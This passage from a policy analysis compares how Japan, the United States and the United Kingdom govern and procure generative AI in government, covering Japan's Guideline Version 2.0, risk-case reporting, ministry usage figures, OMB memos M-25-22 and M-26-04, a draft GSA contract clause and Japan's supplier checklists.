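The Board's agenda for the current year includes more detailed rules for agents. At its July meeting, Board member Shibayama argued that the rules should not demand too much human confirmation or imply that adding a human check is always enough. The chair, Kadobayashi, replied that the rules will tend to encourage human involvement because people expect government not to make mistakes, but that the Board still has to discuss how much, according to the Digital Agency's *The 5th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026). Both points also apply to the current high-risk test, since its third question covers only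 whether someone judges the output, not how well they judge it.

Ministries already audit their information systems. Under Version 2.0, the CAIO must help with audits of generative AI, which should check whether the ministry has carried out its safeguards for high-risk uses. The Executive Committee encourages but does not require CAIOs to share useful findings with the Board.

A risk case is an event in which a risk specific to generative AI could have serious effects, or a sign of such an event. Examples include discriminatory output, false information that harms someone who relied on it, and a complaint from a copyright holder. Version 2.0 adds examples for sound and images, such as a voice that resembles a celebrity's, or a transcription error that distorts an important record. The CAIO must notify the Board's secretariat when a risk case occurs and again after the ministry has dealt with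 it, so that other ministries can learn from it.

Version 2.0 came into force in stages. CAIOs had until 30 June 2026 to set up their ministries' rules and governance. The reporting rules for agents and the other newly included systems applied from 1 July, and the rest from 1 September. The first edition had applied in full only since April 2026, although ministries were supposed to follow it where possible before then, so the 2025 test was in full force for only about five months.

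### The Digital Agency's comparison of six countries

In March 2026 the Digital Agency gave the Board a comparison of government AI rules in Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Singapore, covering organisation, risk assessment, procurement and incident response.

The American column correctly describes the CAIOs, the governance boards and the definition of high-impact AI, but it leaves out most of the minimum practices, including the impact assessment and the test before deployment. The agency notes that the United States has no explicit rules for responding to incidents, only a requirement to stop using AI that performs inadequately. M-25-21 has no equivalent of Japan's central reporting of risk cases, but it does require American agencies to monitor high-impact systems for faults and harms.

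For the UK, the agency correctly mentions cooperation across government and documented procedures for escalating problems, but it omits the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the advice to validate high-risk decisions. A reader who relied on the table would think both countries' rules are less demanding than they are. The Japanese column also soon went out of date. It lists data confidentiality as a factor in assessing risk, but the secretariat proposed deleting the question about confidentiality at the same meeting.

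### How much ministries use generative AI

All 25 ministries had at least one generative AI system in use by the end of September 2025, according to the Digital Agency's *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026). Ministries had 319 generative AI projects at the end of December, and 282 of them were already in use, according to the agency's next periodic report. That is 88 percent, which the agency reports as about 90 percent. Neither figure shows how many officials use the technology. Only 18 ministries had a system open to the whole organisation, and about two-thirds of the projects for officials served a single division or a smaller group.

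Most systems in use were simple ones in which staff type a request or upload a file. But 81 of the 306 projects for officials handled confidential or personal information, up from 58 of 295 three months earlier, and six used confidential information for further training. Ten projects were for people outside government, including four for the general public.

Under either version of the flow chart, those four should have gone to the Board as likely high-risk projects. The public cannot check whether they did, because the Digital Agency withheld the page on high-risk projects. The agency keeps some of the Board's papers private to encourage frank discussion, according to its *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026). That may well help the Board, but it gives the public much less information about risky uses than the American inventories do.

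According to the Board's January minutes, a working group had studied the risks of a chatbot for the general public, and the secretariat said it would share the results with the National Tax Agency. Board member Torisawa pointed out that a chatbot can mislead people by overlooking a relevant exception as well as by inventing facts, and that tax law has many exceptions. Yoshinaga, another member, wanted a clear procedure for passing users to a human. The project was not due to launch until about 2028, so the advice came early enough to affect the design.

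Ministries had reported no risk cases by the end of December 2025. This may be because most of the systems were simple internal tools, but ministries report only the problems they notice and judge serious. At the July 2026 meeting, Sakuma, a member from the AI Governance Association, described a survey of about 50 companies in which 64% acknowledged that they did not know about all their own uses of AI. Such gaps can arise when a supplier adds AI to existing software through an update. Sakuma asked whether ministries had had similar near-misses. The secretariat believed it knew about the AI in use, but accepted that it had to keep checking for omissions.

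The number of users is growing quickly because of Gennai, the Digital Agency's generative AI service for officials. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 officials get access from May 2026, according to a Digital Agency presentation. By May the agency had expanded the plan to a trial for about 180,000. It also wants staff to turn their expertise into "skills" for AI agents and share them across government, which makes the new rule on staff-built agents more important.

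Although the Digital Agency's own staff had access to Gennai, about half had never entered a prompt into it as of August 2025. The secretariat told the Board in January that it had not examined what people were using the general chat function for, because it had seen no need to read their prompts.

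## What the three governments require when they buy AI

All three governments rely heavily on companies for their AI, but their AI rules are addressed to officials. Japan's Executive Committee states that suppliers are not directly subject to the Guideline, so ministries must secure compliance through the tender, the contract and supervision of the supplier. A supplier's duties therefore depend on which requirements officials must impose and which they may choose to impose.

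### From M-24-18 to M-25-22

OMB issued its first memo on buying AI, M-24-18 (*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*), in 2024. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to bring the memo into line with a policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance", according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). On 3 April OMB replaced it with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the slow adoption of AI.

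M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part. A word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, though probably not if an agency uses it mainly for its AI functions.

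Where applicable, agencies must include contract terms on:

- *Training.* The supplier may never use non-public agency inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents.
- *Ownership.* The contract must state which intellectual property belongs to the government and which to the supplier.
- *Lock-in.* The agency needs protection against becoming unable to afford a change of supplier. It can choose the form, such as portable data and models, rights to code, or transparent pricing.
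- *Testing.* The agency must be able to monitor the system regularly. The supplier must allow access and time for independent tests, or run tests that the agency can verify.
- *High-impact uses.* The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21.

OMB leaves other terms optional. It encourages agencies to make suppliers restore the previous version if an update performs badly, and asks them to consider requiring notice of new AI features. It would have been sensible to make this notice mandatory, because an update can leave an agency using a system it never tested.

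M-25-22 also makes it federal policy to "buy American" and maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. But OMB sets no quota or price advantage for American products.

### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB implemented it on 11 December through memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo covers every large language model (LLM) that an agency buys, whatever the use, except in national security systems. Agencies do not have to apply it to free open-source models but should still examine those models.

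The order's first principle, *truth-seeking*, means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, means that it should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

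Agencies must request four things from every LLM supplier: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system (often called a model card), guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If they need more, they can ask about training, built-in instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests. They can also ask which training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. OMB suggests that models used by the public may justify the extra questions. It tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, the numerical values set during training.

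Agencies had to include the principles in new solicitations immediately and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Where practicable, they should amend existing contracts before extending them. In May, two months after the deadline, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the memo to its own purchasing. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

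OMB advises agencies to make these requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Termination is not automatic, but *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned suppliers of "legal exposure" as well as lost contracts.

The case for M-26-04 is that officials cannot see many of the choices developers make about contested subjects, and one widely used model could spread the same slant across government. The four basic requests also add little work, since large developers already publish most of this material.

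The neutrality duty will be hard to apply fairly until agencies agree on how to measure neutrality, because OMB gives no test for it and no threshold for a violation. Two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The executive order also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the bias it opposes, so a supplier might reasonably suspect that the safest model to offer is one that suits the current administration. The disclosure rules seem useful whatever one thinks of the order.

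### A standard clause for federal contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, has tried to turn these policies into standard contract wording. Its draft of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have required contracting officers to insert one clause in all GSA solicitations and contracts for AI. The clause would have overridden suppliers' commercial terms, including terms the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Later that month, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

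GSA published a narrower version of the clause on 17 June that covers only LLMs that process government data (Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026)). After strong objections from industry, GSA added protection for trade secrets and suppliers' existing data, and a cap on liability for decommissioning costs. GSA would also have to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

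Under the revised clause, a company that sells to the government would still have to pass the requirements on to the model's developer and operator, even if they have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). This would close a gap, because agencies often buy AI through resellers who cannot control what the developer does with the data. It may also leave small resellers with promises they cannot persuade a large developer to match. The June text did not yet bind suppliers. Letson and colleagues call it a proposed rule, while BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes it as an advance notice that precedes formal rulemaking.

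### British buying advice

The UK's AI Playbook has a section on buying AI, which offers advice rather than contract terms. It advises teams to start from the problem they want to solve, describe their data needs, find out how the supplier's AI works and consider how to avoid lock-in. In its March 2026 comparison, Japan's Digital Agency counted ten considerations in this advice, including plans for governance and data protection, along with notes on each stage from planning to managing the contract.

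The UK also has a procurement policy note on AI, PPN 02/24 of March 2024, later renumbered PPN 017. It gives buyers optional questions about whether bidders used AI to write their tenders or will use it to deliver the service.

The Government Digital Service, which maintains the Playbook, scheduled an update of the buying section for April 2026, written with the Government Commercial Function. The update's stated aim was to help teams keep strong transparency and ethical standards while using new technology.

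### Japan's 33 requirements

Version 2.0 of the Guideline comes with a procurement checklist of 33 requirements for suppliers. Officials planning a project use it to write the tender specification.

- *Twenty are basic*, which means that they should normally go into every specification. The supplier must be able to name the model and its version, manage inputs and outputs properly, limit harmful and false output, and protect the system from manipulation. It must also be able to design the system with a later change of supplier in mind.
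- *Seven become basic under stated conditions.* If the general public will use the system, people must be able to distinguish its output from a human's, and the supplier must limit discriminatory output and prevent improper influence on users' decisions. The other four concern personal information, intellectual property in outputs, intellectual property in training data, and recovery from incidents where the system must be highly reliable.
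- *Six can earn a bidder extra points.* They include output that fits Japanese language and culture, care for the environment, a choice of several models, and the ability to export saved chats and prompt templates.

The checklist first requires suppliers to be able to declare that they understand and follow the common principles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The government wrote those guidelines to support companies' voluntary efforts, but the checklist makes part of them a normal condition of selling to ministries.

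As with the Guideline's other measures, officials can drop even basic requirements, or add others, to suit the project. The Executive Committee says, for instance, that an internal tool for searching large numbers of documents may not need to meet the requirements on harmful and false output. This example is questionable, since a tool that summarises the documents it finds can summarise them inaccurately. The checklist suggests ways to meet each requirement, but suppliers can propose their own.

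When a ministry buys a service on standard terms, officials must check that the terms do not conflict with the checklists, and consider a negotiated contract if they need more than those terms offer.

### The contract checklist

A second checklist has nine topics that officials should consider covering in the contract or specification: inputs, material derived from inputs, outputs, material derived from outputs, system quality, know-how, deliverables, incidents, and what happens if quality later falls. The sample provisions are optional.

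The Committee warns that without such terms a supplier may be able to use a ministry's inputs as it likes. It recommends a general ban on using inputs for anything except providing the service, and clear conditions for any training. The contract should also require the supplier to limit the damage after a serious incident, help find the cause and, within reason, hand over relevant data, which can include training data.

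There is little public evidence of how the checklists work in actual tenders. The most useful source is the secretariat's January 2026 paper on revising them. The first contract checklist was written for contracts in which the supplier promises a finished result, which did not fit the way ministries were buying generative AI. The paper cites a contract guide by the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body. According to the guide, suppliers often cannot guarantee performance because they cannot predict every prompt, and they may be unable to return data once someone has entered it into an AI system. The secretariat wanted the contract checklist to state more clearly that suppliers would not use inputs for training, and it wanted to soften some overly categorical requirements in the procurement checklist.

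Version 2.0 lets a ministry pay for work to improve a model's output when the supplier cannot promise a given level of accuracy. This is more realistic than requiring a guarantee, but it leaves the ministry with a weaker claim against the supplier if the system performs badly.

### Cloud security, DeepSeek and start-ups

If a cloud service will handle confidential information, ministries should normally choose it from the register of the government's Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP). A cloud company that registers its platform for building AI services does not have to register each model on the platform separately. ISMAP deals with data security, so officials must still apply the Guideline to other risks, such as false answers.

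A Japanese government notice of 6 February 2025 concerns "DeepSeek and other generative AI". DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose chatbot had become popular worldwide a few weeks earlier. The notice warns that if a service keeps its servers abroad, that country's law applies and its authorities may censor or seize data. A ministry must seek advice from the National Cybersecurity Office before deciding for itself whether to use such a service, even a free one, but the notice does not ban DeepSeek.

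To support domestic industry, the Executive Committee tells officials to give start-ups credit when evaluating bids, under rules dating from January 2024. Officials should also consider buying through the Digital Marketplace, an online catalogue run by the Digital Agency and meant to make government contracts more accessible to smaller firms. But the Guideline does not tell ministries to prefer Japanese models. A foreign model can earn the same extra points as a domestic one for handling the Japanese language and local customs well.

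### What suppliers have to accept

| | United States | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data use | Contracts must ban training of public or commercial AI on non-public data without consent | Teams should describe data needs and take legal advice | Officials should consider terms on permitted uses, including training |
| Lock-in | Contracts must include protection, but agencies choose the form | Teams should consider how to avoid it | Ease of switching is basic; exporting chats and prompts earns extra points |
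| Disclosure | Agencies must request four items for LLMs and may request more | Buyers may ask about AI in bids and services | Model name and version are basic; officials should try to obtain details of training data |
| Neutrality | Contracts for LLMs must include the two principles | Teams should consider sources of bias | Limits on bias are basic for public systems |
| Domestic industry | Policy of buying American AI | None of the Playbook's principles favours British AI | Start-ups get credit in evaluation |
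| Enforcement | Agencies can terminate if a supplier refuses to correct a violation of the principles | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

The rules on training differ less in practice than they appear to in the table. The Executive Committee warns that a ministry may break Japan's privacy law if it enters personal information into a system that uses the data for anything beyond answering the prompt. Officials must therefore check that the supplier will not train on that information. The American ban is firmer for other confidential information because it does not depend on an official choosing to include it.

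Japan and the US are both concerned about foreign influence on the neutrality of AI models. Japan's checklist suggests asking suppliers whether a model restricts its answers on certain subjects because of laws in the developer's country, which is similar to OMB's optional question about foreign regulations. The Committee also lists departures from political neutrality among the risks of using AI in policy work, but it does not make neutrality a separate contract duty.

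Japan and the United States could still make conflicting demands on a supplier. Japan suggests, as one measure, that an image generator asked for pictures of people in a certain occupation should show no skew in sex, age or race. An American official could see the same feature as the kind of social agenda that the executive order is meant to keep out.

Japan has one check on purchases that M-25-22 lacks. Each ministry must set up a process for checking its generative AI contracts against the Guideline, and the Digital Agency reviews planned systems and their safeguards as part of its oversight of government IT projects. American agencies must include more terms in their contracts, but M-25-22 does not require them to show those terms to anyone outside the agency before signing.
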